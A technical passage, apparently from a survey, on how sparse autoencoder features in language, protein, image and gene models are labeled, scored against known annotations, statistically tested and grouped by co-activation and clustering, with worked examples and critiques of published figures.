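Andrylie and colleagues paid about $50 to process 540 features, $5 for writing the labels and $45 for scoring them. At the same rate, processing would cost about $1,520 for a dictionary of 16,384 features and about $1.1 million for the roughly 12 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

Paulo and colleagues estimated that a cheaper model, Llama 3.1 70B, could label a million features for $200. Scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each would cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with $18,700 for token-by-token simulation. At these rates, 16,384 features would cost about $3 to label and $207 to score with both tests. Scoring costs more than labeling in either case, because the scorer must read many more passages than the model that writes the label. Many studies therefore score only a sample of the features.

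### A dictionary with nearly every feature scored

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, scored almost everything. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts reports on chest X-rays, and GPT-4o produced labels for 16,299 of them, or 99.5%. They tested the labels by detection and report the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

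$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and about 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. The best labels were specific, such as one for the placement or removal of chest tubes, which had an F1 of 0.96.

The team treats an F1 of 0.5 as chance, which is right for a scorer that flips a coin on a balanced test. But a scorer that answers "yes" every time gets a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. A label vague enough to fit every radiology report could get that score without containing any information about the feature. Recall was consistently higher than precision here, so some of the roughly 8,500 labels between 0.5 and 0.75 may be no better than the ones below 0.5.

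This pattern is the reverse of the one in Andrylie and colleagues' study, perhaps partly because the tests were designed differently. Bouzid and colleagues wrote labels from the top tenth of activations and tested them on the top fifth, so a label could miss the weak activations without scoring lower. Radiology reports also resemble one another much more than passages in 15 languages do, so a label can easily fit too many of them.

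The half of the dictionary with low scores may still be meaningful. MAIRA-2 reads images and text, but GPT-4o saw only text, because the team doubted that it could interpret X-rays reliably. A feature that responds to something visible in the scan could easily get a generic label. Seventeen features share the label "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", with an F1 of 0.50, so counting them as 17 features for comparing scans would rest on almost no evidence.

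Removing low-scoring labels before counting helps with this, but it also skews which features are counted. Andrylie and colleagues found that features more specific to one language tended to have higher-scoring labels, so a count restricted to high scores would overrepresent language-specific features.

### Labels in a fixed notation

Ordinary English also makes labels harder to count, because two features with the same behaviour can get differently worded labels. Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write labels in a small formal language instead. They call these labels semantic regexes, after the regular expressions programmers use to search text. The language has three basic units, which modifiers can restrict or combine.

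| Part | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Words in the category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | Colour words in political text, such as "Green Party" |
| Sequence | `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` | A time followed by "p.m." |

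Other modifiers mark alternatives and optional parts. The team tested the labels on 100 features per layer from three dictionaries, one for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma 2 2B. The labels were broadly as accurate as plain English ones, although statistical tests confirmed this only for some combinations of measure and dictionary. The new labels had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for English labels in the style of Paulo and colleagues.

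A consistency test labelled the same GPT-2 features five times, each time from different random examples. Semantic regexes were identical in 33.6% of comparisons, against 12.2% and 0.0% for the two kinds of English label. About two-thirds of the semantic regex comparisons therefore still gave different labels for the same feature. The notation allows several correct ways to write the same pattern, so counting identical labels would miss many duplicates.

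The notation also lets researchers measure how complicated each label is. Across 1,000 features per layer, the average number of parts in a label rose with depth. Labels with a single unit became less common, and fields replaced some of the lexemes. Boggust and colleagues conclude that features become more complex and abstract in later layers, which fits earlier research using other methods.

However, label length is an imperfect measure of complexity. When a feature responds to several unrelated things, the language model may list them all. One label in the study is a long list of alternatives, including "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and other symbols. It counts as complex, just as a long label for one intricate concept would. The rise across layers could therefore come partly from features that are harder to describe.

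People can use the notation with little training. In one study, 24 AI experts read labels and wrote phrases they thought would activate each feature, along with one near miss. For 9 of 12 features, they separated activating phrases from near misses at least as well with the notation as with English labels. One English label added that the phrase "expected to" indicates anticipation, and a participant wrongly assumed that the feature would ignore the phrase when it didn't have that meaning.

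### Sorting features into categories

Even consistent labels are too specific to give an overview, so researchers sort them into broader categories and report the share in each. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses SAE features from GPT-2 XL to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories, and sorts those features into five categories. For each feature, GPT-4 read the 20 tokens that activated it most strongly, each with a little context, then wrote a description and chose a category. Semantic features follow meaning, syntactic features follow grammatical role, and lexical features follow the form of a word. Prediction features track the model's uncertainty about the next token, and features with no consistent pattern are classed as "other".

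The share of features with each label changes with depth. Lexical features fall from 55% at layer 0 to 5% at layer 44, while semantic features rise from 8% to a peak of 41% at layer 24 and then drop to 22%. Some of these numbers depend on the choice of threshold. To be labeled a prediction feature, a feature must have a correlation above 0.5 with a measure of uncertainty. Lowering that threshold to 0.3 raises the prediction share at layer 24 from 18% to 24% and reduces the semantic share from 41% to 37%.

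Two graduate students in computational linguistics checked 500 features per layer, 100 from each of GPT-4's categories. Guo and colleagues report 14% disagreement and a kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The paper's own table of GPT-4's answers against the human ones gives a less favourable result. For layer 24, it shows agreement on 82% of semantic features, 86% of syntactic, 84% of lexical, 79% of prediction and 62% of "other". The average is 78.6%, which means 21% disagreement. Chance agreement is 20% in this design, so kappa would be (0.786 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 0.73. The text also gives 11% as the share of semantic features that the annotators moved elsewhere, while the table implies 18%. The figures of 14% and 0.81 might describe how well the two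 students agreed with each other, but the paper does not present them that way.

Guo and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus sort 200 of the features. It agreed with GPT-4 more often than the students did in four of the five categories. For semantic features, its kappa with GPT-4 was 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the students. The two language models may make some of the same mistakes, so their agreement can't replace a human check.

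### Correcting the shares

The human check can be used to correct GPT-4's totals. Let $q_i$ be the share of features that GPT-4 put in category $i$, and $c_{ij}$ the fraction of those that the annotators put in category $j$. If we treat the annotators as correct, the true share of category $j$ is

$$\pi_j=\sum_i q_i\,c_{ij}$$

For semantic features at layer 24, this gives 0.41 × 0.82 + 0.22 × 0.03 + 0.11 × 0.05 + 0.18 × 0.04 + 0.08 × 0.06 = 0.36. The same calculation for every category gives the following shares.

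| Category | GPT-4's share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 41% | 36.0% |
| Syntactic | 22% | 21.7% |
| Lexical | 11% | 11.9% |
| Prediction | 18% | 16.7% |
| Other | 8% | 13.7% |

The correction is largest for "other", the smallest category, which Guo and colleagues describe as the uninterpretable features. By the annotators' standard, there are about 70% more of these features than GPT-4 reported. GPT-4 assigned "other" to only about 36% of the features that the annotators would put there, and gave the rest a more meaningful category. With 100 features checked per category, the sampling error on the corrected share of 13.7% is about 1.5 percentage points, too small to explain the gap.

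A more general formula shows why small categories suffer most. Let $\pi$ be a category's true share, $t$ the true-positive rate (the fraction of its members that the classifier finds) and $f$ the false-positive rate (the fraction of all other features that it wrongly includes). The observed share is

$$q=t\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

Suppose 82 of 16,384 features, or 0.5%, are about legal text. A classifier finds a fraction $t$ = 90% of them and wrongly includes a fraction $f$ = 2% of the rest. It then labels 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.995 = 2.44% of the dictionary as legal, or about 400 features, of which only 74 are about legal text. The classifier is right about 98% of features, but its count is almost five times the true number. For a category that makes up 60% of the dictionary, the same error rates would give a measured share of 54.8%,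 which is slightly too low. The two kinds of error cancel out only when the true share is $f/(f+1-t)$, here about 17%.

The corrected figure depends on accurate estimates of $t$ and $f$, which may differ between layers. Guo and colleagues' table for layer 24 implies a false-positive rate of about 12% for semantic features. At layer 0, GPT-4 called only 8% of features semantic, so applying the layer-24 rates would give a negative share. GPT-4 probably produces fewer false positives at layer 0, where more than half of the features respond to the form of a word.

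Checking counts of rare categories also requires a very large sample. If a researcher estimated the 2% false-positive rate in the legal example from 500 features outside the category, the standard error would be about 0.6 percentage points, more than the 0.5% share being measured. Reading a sample of the 400 features that the classifier selected is more practical. About 18% would be correct, which gives an estimate of 74. This estimate would still omit the eight or so legal features that the classifier missed among the other 16,000. Some newer systems use agents to test and revise each label before anyone counts it, which may reduce these errors, but people still need to check the final categories in the same way.

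## How are features matched to a list of known concepts?

Some datasets come with labels that show where each concept occurs. Biologists have marked binding sites and other regions in many thousands of proteins, and annotators have labeled the objects in large photo collections. Researchers can compare a dictionary's features with these labels directly, without asking a language model to describe the features. The comparison measures the overlap between the positions where a feature is active and the positions where a concept is labeled. Anyone can repeat it, but it only finds concepts that annotators have labeled.

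### Scoring a pair

A program first counts a feature as on wherever its activation exceeds a threshold. It then compares those positions with the annotated ones. Suppose a feature is on at 200 positions, and 150 of them lie inside an annotation that covers 600. Precision is 150/200 = 0.75 and recall is 150/600 = 0.25, which gives an F1 score of 0.375.

Moving the threshold changes all three numbers. If a lower threshold turns the feature on at 500 positions, 300 of them inside the annotation, precision drops to 0.60, recall rises to 0.50 and F1 to 0.55. The program tries several thresholds for each pair of feature and concept and keeps the best result.

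Keeping the best-matching feature for each concept shows how many of the listed concepts the dictionary covers, while keeping every feature-concept pair above some score shows how many features have a match. These counts can differ widely because hundreds of features may match the same concept.

### Narrow features and long annotations

In the best-known use of this procedure, Simon and Zou (2024, *InterPLM*) studied the smallest version of ESM-2, a language model that reads a protein as a chain of amino acids, or residues, with one token for each. They trained dictionaries of 10,240 features on each of its six layers and compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that experts maintain by hand.

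Ordinary per-residue recall worked badly here. One feature fires only on two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of residues long, so its precision is perfect but its recall is 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore kept precision per residue but redefined recall as the share of domains in which the feature fires at least once. This feature fires in all 45 test domains, so its recall and F1 both become 1.0.

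The modified score measures whether a feature identifies a kind of domain, not whether it marks the domain's full extent. It is also lenient, because a feature firing at random on 1% of residues would hit about 95% of domains that are 300 residues long. Low precision keeps such a feature's score down when the concept is rare, but less so when the concept is common. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used the same score on a model that predicts protein structures. In one of its label sets, 37% of residues belong to helices, so a feature that was always on would score 0.54 for "helix", which is above Simon and Zou's threshold of 0.5 for a match.

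By that standard, they found up to 2,548 matching features in a layer, covering up to 143 concepts. Among individual neurons, they found at most 46 matches in a layer, covering at most 15 concepts. The difference in matches is partly due to size, since each layer has 32 times as many features as neurons. At most 25% of a layer's features matched a concept, compared with 14% of its neurons. The difference in concepts is stronger evidence for the SAE, although having more features also gives more chances to match each concept.

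Simon and Zou also shuffled the values within each set of ESM-2's weights, trained new SAEs on the scrambled model's activations and repeated the matching. No feature matched a biological concept, but hundreds matched single amino acids. Each amino acid is a separate token, so even a network with random weights gives it a recognisable activation. A feature for cysteine is therefore little evidence that ESM-2 learned anything about cysteine, while a feature for a protein kinase domain depends on the trained weights. Simon and Zou tried fewer training settings for the scrambled model, six per layer instead of 20, but this is unlikely to explain why no feature matched a biological concept.

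The control matters because amino acids are also the easiest concepts to match. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, took the best feature for each concept in each of 21 layers. The average F1 was 0.84 for amino acids, 0.67 for secondary structure (such as helices and strands) and 0.21 for Swiss-Prot's functional annotations. Amino acids would therefore account for much of a single average over all concepts, even though a scrambled model can also match them.

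The number of matched concepts depends on both the model and the SAE. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) applied Simon and Zou's score to 476 concepts. With dictionaries of equal size, a 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 gave 233 matched concepts, and the 8-million-parameter version gave 72 or 95, depending on the SAE's design. Simon and Zou had found 143 for the same 8-million-parameter model, using other SAEs and a slightly different list of concepts.

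### One feature or several

All these counts match each concept to a single feature, so they miss concepts that the SAE has split across several. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) compared this one-to-one matching with a many-to-one method, using SAEs for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two annotated collections, one of birds and one of everyday scenes.

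Their method builds a small group of features that counts as on whenever any member is on. The earlier annotation covers 600 positions. Feature A is on at 200 positions, 150 of them inside the annotation, for an F1 of 0.375. Feature B is on at 200 other positions, 180 of them inside, for an F1 of 0.45. The method picks B first, removes the 180 annotated positions where B is on, and finds the feature that best fits the remaining 420. If that is A, the pair is on at 400 positions, 330 of them correct, and F1 rises to 0.66. A third feature that added 60 correct positions and 240 wrong ones would lower F1 to 0.60, so the method would stop at two.

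Klotz and colleagues allowed at most three features per concept. Groups of features consistently outscored single features. Scores were usually highest when the selection step favoured precision over recall, which makes sense because a later feature can add missing positions but can't remove wrong ones.

Larger dictionaries and more flexible matching rules both produce more matches by chance. The team therefore subtracted the score that an untrained SAE got with the same rule. The adjusted scores did not always rise with dictionary size. For one SAE design on the bird images, they peaked at 512 features and then fell.

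One-to-one matching assumes that every concept has its own feature. The many-to-one method assumes that a concept is a union of separate cases, such as "bird" split into one feature for gulls and another for owls. But some concepts require several features to be on at once. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly", which an SAE might split into a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies. A union of these two would also fire on a bird with striped wings and a plain belly, and the many-to-one method can't require both features to be on.

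A probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, can combine all the features by giving each a positive or negative weight. In Boltz-1, the best single feature for strands had an F1 of 0.51, while a probe on the model's original activations reached 0.82. Jedryszek and colleagues found that a probe using all the SAE's features recovered about 97% of the original probe's performance on average, so most of the information was still in the SAE but spread across multiple features.

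A feature can also score highly by matching something that accompanies the concept, such as the background of a photograph. Klotz and colleagues tested for this by using an image editor to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute. If the matched features encode the attribute, they should turn on when it is added and off when it is removed. For TopK dictionaries on the bird images, matching scores improved as the dictionaries grew to 2,048 features, but performance on the edited pairs peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. On the everyday scenes, the many-to-one matching score had almost no correlation with performance on the edited pairs. Matching in the larger dictionaries was picking out features that occurred alongside the attributes but did not respond to them.

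### Enrichment tests on lists of genes

Some databases record which genes work together instead of marking positions in a sequence. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, used them to label features in Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on the gene activity of tens of millions of single cells. In both models, each token stands for a gene. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it activated most strongly on average and tested whether unusually many belonged to the same known group, such as a metabolic pathway.

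This is an enrichment test, and the usual version is Fisher's exact test. If $K$ of $N$ genes belong to a pathway, the probability that a random list of $n$ genes contains at least $k$ of them is

$$p=\sum_{j\ge k}\frac{\binom{K}{j}\binom{N-K}{n-j}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

If a pathway contains 100 of 10,000 genes, a random list of 20 genes would include 0.2 pathway genes on average, and three or more about once in 1,000 lists. These figures depend on the background, which is the set of genes that could have appeared in the list. If the background were only 5,000 genes and still included all 100 pathway genes, three or more would appear about seven times as often.

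In Kendiukhov's atlas, 43,241 of the 82,525 live features from Geneformer's 18 layers (52.4%) had at least one significant annotation. For scGPT, the share was 31.0% of 24,527 features. These percentages can't be compared with the F1 results on proteins, because the enrichment test uses only each feature's top 20 genes. A feature could pass with three genes from a 100-gene pathway in its top 20 and never fire on the other 97.

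A separate experiment suggests that the annotations are somewhat related to Geneformer's computation. Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-annotated features at one layer, one at a time. For the median feature, this changed the model's output 2.36 times as much for genes in the feature's annotated group as for other genes.

The atlas gave a much weaker result for regulation, or which genes control which others. Kendiukhov used data from cells in which experimenters had suppressed single genes, including 48 transcription factors, which switch other genes on or off. Suppression changed at least one feature for 92 of 100 genes. But the changed features matched the transcription factor's known target genes for only three of the 48 factors. With SAEs trained on more varied tissue, the count rose to five, but none of the original three were among them, so the small improvement looks like noise.

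Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer represents which genes are active together but very little about which genes control others, and that this limit comes from the model and not from the SAE. However, the test could easily miss real effects, because an average of only 2.54 features responded to each suppressed gene and the database of known targets covers only a fraction of the true targets.

### Four million comparisons

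Comparing 10,000 features with 433 concepts requires 4.33 million tests. If no feature were related to any concept, about 4,330 pairs would still pass at p = 0.001 by chance. Trying five thresholds per pair, as Simon and Zou did, makes chance matches even more likely.

The highest of many scores also usually overstates the true match, because it is likely to be high partly by chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it is worst for rare concepts. In the Boltz-1 study, for example, phosphoserine, a chemical modification, had only 26 labelled residues, and the search covered 2,048 features.

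Testing matches on held-out data removes much of this exaggeration. Simon and Zou chose their feature-concept pairs on 25,000 proteins and counted only those that also scored above 0.5 on another 25,000. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment with a stricter split, which uses 60% of the text to train the SAE, 20% to select features and 20% to test them. The experiment's first run also compared each feature with a control that fired about as often, because a feature that fires often overlaps more with any annotation.

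A permutation baseline directly estimates how high a score chance can produce. Jedryszek and colleagues shifted each protein's labels along the chain, wrapping those that ran off the end back to the start. This keeps the number and length of the annotated stretches but breaks their alignment with the activations. They then repeated the whole search for the best feature and subtracted the resulting F1 from the F1 obtained with the original labels.

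Repeating the search matters because a best score can only be compared fairly with another best score. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives an example from a language model. The largest difference in any feature's average activation between two groups of inputs was 31.55. When the inputs were randomly reassigned to groups, the largest difference averaged 1.43 over 200 repetitions and never came near 31.55.

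In the Boltz-1 study, the baseline revealed some false matches. Single features sometimes beat the probe, mostly for rare concepts on which the probe scored near zero. But the team had selected and scored the features on the same proteins, while testing the probes on held-out ones. The features' advantage largely disappeared once the team subtracted the baseline. The team describes its baselines as generally near zero, which is hard to believe for helices, since a feature that fires often will fire on part of most helices by chance.

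### Controlling false discoveries

Subtracting a baseline corrects a score but does not settle which of several million pairs to accept. The most common rule is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false matches among those accepted. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{m}\,q$$

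and accepts the first $i$ pairs, where $q$ is the share of false matches that the researcher will tolerate. Suppose 20,000 of the 4.33 million pairs pass at p = 0.001. Chance alone would produce up to 4,330 of them, or 22%, so a researcher who wants at most 5% has to use a stricter cut-off.

Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) applied such a rule in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, using new dictionaries of 10,240 features for the small ESM-2 model. For each feature, they shuffled the active positions within every protein 100 times, recomputed the score each time, and derived a p-value. They then applied the procedure across all 10,240 features with $q$ = 0.05. The Boltz-1 study did not apply such a rule to its pairs.

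With 100 shuffles, the smallest p-value the usual formula can give is 1/101, or about 0.01. The procedure would therefore accept nothing unless roughly 2,000 features reached that minimum. This did not matter because so many features passed. At layer 4, 61% had a significant match with a residue-level database annotation, and 93% with the local shape of the protein chain.

Under 20% of features had passed Simon and Zou's test on the same model. Most of the gap arises because the tests measure different things. Setlur and colleagues warn that significance shows only that a match is better than chance, and chance is very easy to beat here because a feature typically fires on about 1% of a protein's residues. Shuffling single positions may make it even easier to beat, because shuffling breaks up any runs of neighbouring residues on which a feature fires. Sliding the labels would have kept those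 runs intact.

The 5% limit also applies only to the units that went into the procedure, which in Kendiukhov's Geneformer atlas are pairs of a feature and a gene group. The atlas has 336,067 significant pairs. If 5% are false, that is about 16,800 pairs, and many could belong to features with no true annotation. Well over 5% of the 43,241 annotated features could then have only false annotations.

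If one feature tracks a concept and a second often fires alongside it, both will pass a permutation test. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) separates such cases with a method called knockoffs, which creates a synthetic copy of each feature. The copy has the same correlations with the other features but no independent link to the labels. A classifier then receives the originals and copies together, and a feature is kept only if the classifier relies on it much more than on its copy.

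Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features of one dictionary on positive and negative film reviews, and selected 129 with a target false discovery rate of 10%. Enkhbayar treats the other 383 as noise or spurious correlation, but a feature related to sentiment could also fail the test because it duplicates a selected feature or its effect is too small to detect. The copies used in the test were also based on a bell-shaped distribution, which fits SAE activations poorly because so many are exactly zero.

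### A suitable background

A feature can match a concept but be less specific than the concept's name suggests. For example, zinc binds mainly to two amino acids, cysteine and histidine. If these made up 5% of all residues and 10% of them bound zinc, zinc sites would be about 0.5% of the total. A feature that fired on cysteines and histidines at random would then hit a zinc site 10% of the time, a 20-fold enrichment over all residues, even though it carried no information about zinc binding beyond the type of amino acid.

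Jedryszek and Crook avoided this by comparing each feature only with residues of the types it fires on. Four zinc features were still 6 to 13 times more likely to fire at zinc sites than at other cysteines and histidines. Another feature fired on 9 of the 23 copies of a short pattern found in kinases, a 114-fold enrichment among histidines. Across the features they tested, every claim about the type of residue held up, but only 11 of 16 claims about the residue's surroundings did.

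### Features without a match

The simplest explanation for an unmatched feature is a gap in the annotations. Swiss-Prot records helices only where experimenters have determined them. Jedryszek and colleagues scored probes on the same activations against Swiss-Prot and against labels from a program that classifies every residue using the protein's structure. For helices, F1 was 0.41 against Swiss-Prot and 0.85 against the program's labels. Of the residues scored as false positives against Swiss-Prot, 90% were helical. Simon and Zou found a feature that fires on a pattern called the Nudix box. It also fired strongly on a protein without that label in Swiss-Prot, but another database lists a Nudix pattern for the protein.

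The concept a feature represents may also be missing from the list. Three of Simon and Zou's features respond to different sites in glycosyltransferases, a family of enzymes, but match no Swiss-Prot concept. Simon and Zou also had a language model describe 1,200 features and predict their activations from the descriptions. The accuracy of these predictions was barely correlated (0.11) with how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot, so a feature without a match can be as easy to describe as one with a match.

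In other cases, the concept is on the list but the feature covers only part of it. Several features may share the concept, or the feature may not fire where a more specific one fires instead. A rare feature may not fire often enough in the sample to pass any test. Some unmatched features may also be artifacts of SAE training that don't correspond to anything in the model.

Kendiukhov tried to estimate how many of Geneformer's unannotated features are noise. Between 95% and 98.5% of them tended to fire together with annotated features. This is weak evidence that they have biological meaning, because the analysis sorted nearly all features into only 6 to 12 groups per layer, so almost any feature would have landed in a group with annotated ones. Kendiukhov accepts this objection and claims only that most of these features are probably not random noise.

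## How are related features grouped?

Kendiukhov's clustering produced 6 to 12 groups of features per layer, too few for sharing a group to be strong evidence that two features are related. Besides the number of groups, a researcher chooses how to measure similarity between features, how high a similarity score must be to count, and which algorithm turns the scores into groups. Each choice can change the groups even if the model and the SAE stay the same.

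### Kinds of similarity

Comparing decoder directions takes the least computation, because it needs no text. A high cosine similarity means that two features add similar vectors to the activation. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that it does not show whether the features fire on the same tokens or whether one affects the other. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that the encoder, not the decoder direction, determines whether a feature fires. In a TopK dictionary, a feature can point in the right direction for a concept but almost never fire, because other features usually have larger values.

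Co-activation measures whether features fire together, either on the same token or in the same passage. The result depends on the text sample as well as the model. For example, features for wine and French would often fire together in a sample full of French wine reviews.

Features can also be compared by their labels. A separate model turns each label into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors measures how similar the labels are. This can link features that share a subject but never fire together, such as one for African rivers and one for Asian rivers. However, any labelling error carries over into the comparison, and the seventeen MAIRA-2 features with the same vague label would end up in one group.

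Finally, researchers can compare the tokens around each feature's activations. Two features that fire on different symbols in the same kind of computer code would get a high similarity score, even if they never fired on the same token.

There is some reason to expect features that activate together to have similar directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress records of which words occur in pieces of internet text. Words that tended to occur together had similar directions in the trained networks, so the overlap between them helped the reconstruction instead of adding noise.

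### Measuring co-activation

For two features, let $n_{11}$ be the number of tokens on which both fire, $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers on which only one fires, and $n_{00}$ the number on which neither does. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables:

$$\phi=\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

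It is 1 when the features always fire together, 0 when they do so as often as chance predicts, and negative when they do so less often. The Jaccard index ignores the tokens on which neither fires:

$$J=\frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}}$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing whether one feature fires reduces the uncertainty about the other. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H=-\sum_s p_s\log p_s$, where $p_s$ is the share of tokens in state $s$. A single feature has two states, firing and silent, and a pair of features has four. Normalised mutual information is

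$$\mathrm{NMI}=\frac{H_g+H_h-H_{gh}}{\sqrt{H_g\,H_h}}$$

where $H_g$ and $H_h$ are the entropies of the two features and $H_{gh}$ is the entropy of the pair. If the features are unrelated, $H_{gh}$ equals $H_g+H_h$ and the measure is 0.

In the Danube table, F2 ("rivers") and F3 ("water and ice") fire together on two of the eight tokens, which gives a phi of 0.58 and a Jaccard index of 0.5. F1 ("German text") and F4 ("end of sentence") fire together on the last full stop, but their phi is 0. F1 fires on half of the tokens and F4 on a quarter, so they would share one token in eight by chance.

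The measures can rank the same pairs in opposite orders.

| | Rare pair | Frequent pair | Unrelated frequent pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature fires on | 1% of tokens | 50% | 50% |
| Both fire on | 0.5% | 30% | 25% |
| Phi | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0 |

Phi and mutual information are much higher for the rare pair, because its features share 50 times as many tokens as expected by chance, while the frequent pair shares only 1.2 times as many. The Jaccard index is higher for the frequent pair, and its value for the rare pair is the same as for two unrelated frequent features. Clustering by the Jaccard index will therefore tend to group frequent features together.

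Phi can be high only when two features fire at similar frequencies. If a feature that fires on 1% of tokens always fires alongside one that fires on 50%, their phi is only 0.10. Grouping features by phi can therefore separate a general feature from more specific ones that fire only when it does. The overlap coefficient, which divides $n_{11}$ by the smaller feature's total number of firings, is 1, its maximum, for this pair.

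The unit of text over which features are counted together matters as much as the formula. A feature for Monday and one for Tuesday rarely fire on the same token, but they often fire in the same document. Counts over long blocks therefore tend to group features by subject or type of document, while counts over single tokens group features that respond to the same words. Longer units also make most features look common. A feature that fires on 0.25% of tokens would appear in about 47% of 256-token blocks if its firings were independent.

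### Features that avoid each other

Some features belong together because they divide a concept between them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that vary along a scale or a cycle, such as years, temperatures and days of the week. In their SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, each feature typically covered part of the range. Some of the features for years responded to the last digit, firing on every tenth year, while others responded to the decade.

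Phi hardly registers avoidance between rare features. If two features each fire on 1% of tokens, chance predicts that they share 0.01% of tokens. If they share only a tenth of that, phi is −0.009, which looks like no relation. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues used an Ising model from physics instead. It sets $s_i$ to 1 if feature $i$ fires and −1 if it does not, and fits

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

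The terms $h_i$ absorb the firing rates, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the relation between two features that remains after accounting for all the others. With only two features, the coupling is

$$J_{12}=\tfrac14\ln\frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}}$$

This gives −0.58 for the pair that fire together less often than expected by chance, 1.32 for the rare pair in the table and 0.20 for the frequent pair. In a larger model, two features that fire together only because each fires with a third should get a coupling near zero.

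The team compared five measures on nine features, the top three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one feature fires given that the other does) separated the three concepts best. Decoder cosine similarity and the correlation of activation values failed to separate them. The test was very small, but it shows that comparing decoder directions can miss groups that co-activation finds. Conditional co-activation worked only because features for the same concept fired together fairly often, which fits the team's wider finding that these SAEs cover a concept with many overlapping features instead of dividing it neatly among them.

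The researchers applied the Ising method to a whole dictionary and recovered groups of features for temperature, colours and political bias. They also found a group they had not looked for, concerning measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They still call this kind of analysis a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the statistics.

### Spectral clustering

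Most grouping methods treat the features as points in a network, with an edge between two features whose weight is their similarity. Spectral clustering then finds groups with strong edges inside them and weak edges between them. Von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, sets out the steps:

1. Build the matrix of edge weights $W$, dropping weak edges if desired.
2. Add up each feature's edge weights, put the totals on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and compute the Laplacian $L=D-W$.
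3. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues, where $k$ is the number of groups wanted.
4. Describe each feature by its $k$ entries in those eigenvectors.
5. Group these short descriptions with k-means, which places $k$ centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

It works because of an identity. If every feature $i$ gets a number $f_i$, then

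$$f^{\top}Lf=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(f_i-f_j)^2$$

This sum is small when strongly connected features have similar numbers, and the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues are the assignments that keep it small.

If four features have a similarity of 1 between A and B, 1 between C and D, 0.1 between B and C, and 0 between all other pairs, the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian are 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.1. The eigenvector for 0 gives every feature the same number, so it doesn't separate them. The next is proportional to (1, 0.9, −0.9, −1), which puts A and B on one side and C and D on the other. The jump from 0.095 to 2 suggests two groups, and researchers often choose the number of groups, $k$, by looking for such a jump. When groups overlap, as subjects in text usually do, the eigenvalues may rise smoothly, and $k$ is then largely the researcher's choice.

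The rule for keeping edges also matters. A fixed threshold can leave an unusual feature with no edges. Linking every feature to its ten nearest neighbours avoids this, but it also links features that resemble no others. Von Luxburg knew of no theoretical results on how the choice of rule affects the groups. The method also needs weights of zero or more, so negative phi or cosine values must be adjusted first. Setting them to zero makes negatively related features look unrelated.

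### Leiden community detection

The Leiden algorithm does not need the number of groups in advance. It looks for a grouping with a high value of some quality measure, commonly modularity:

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_c\left(e_c-\gamma\frac{K_c^2}{2m}\right)$$

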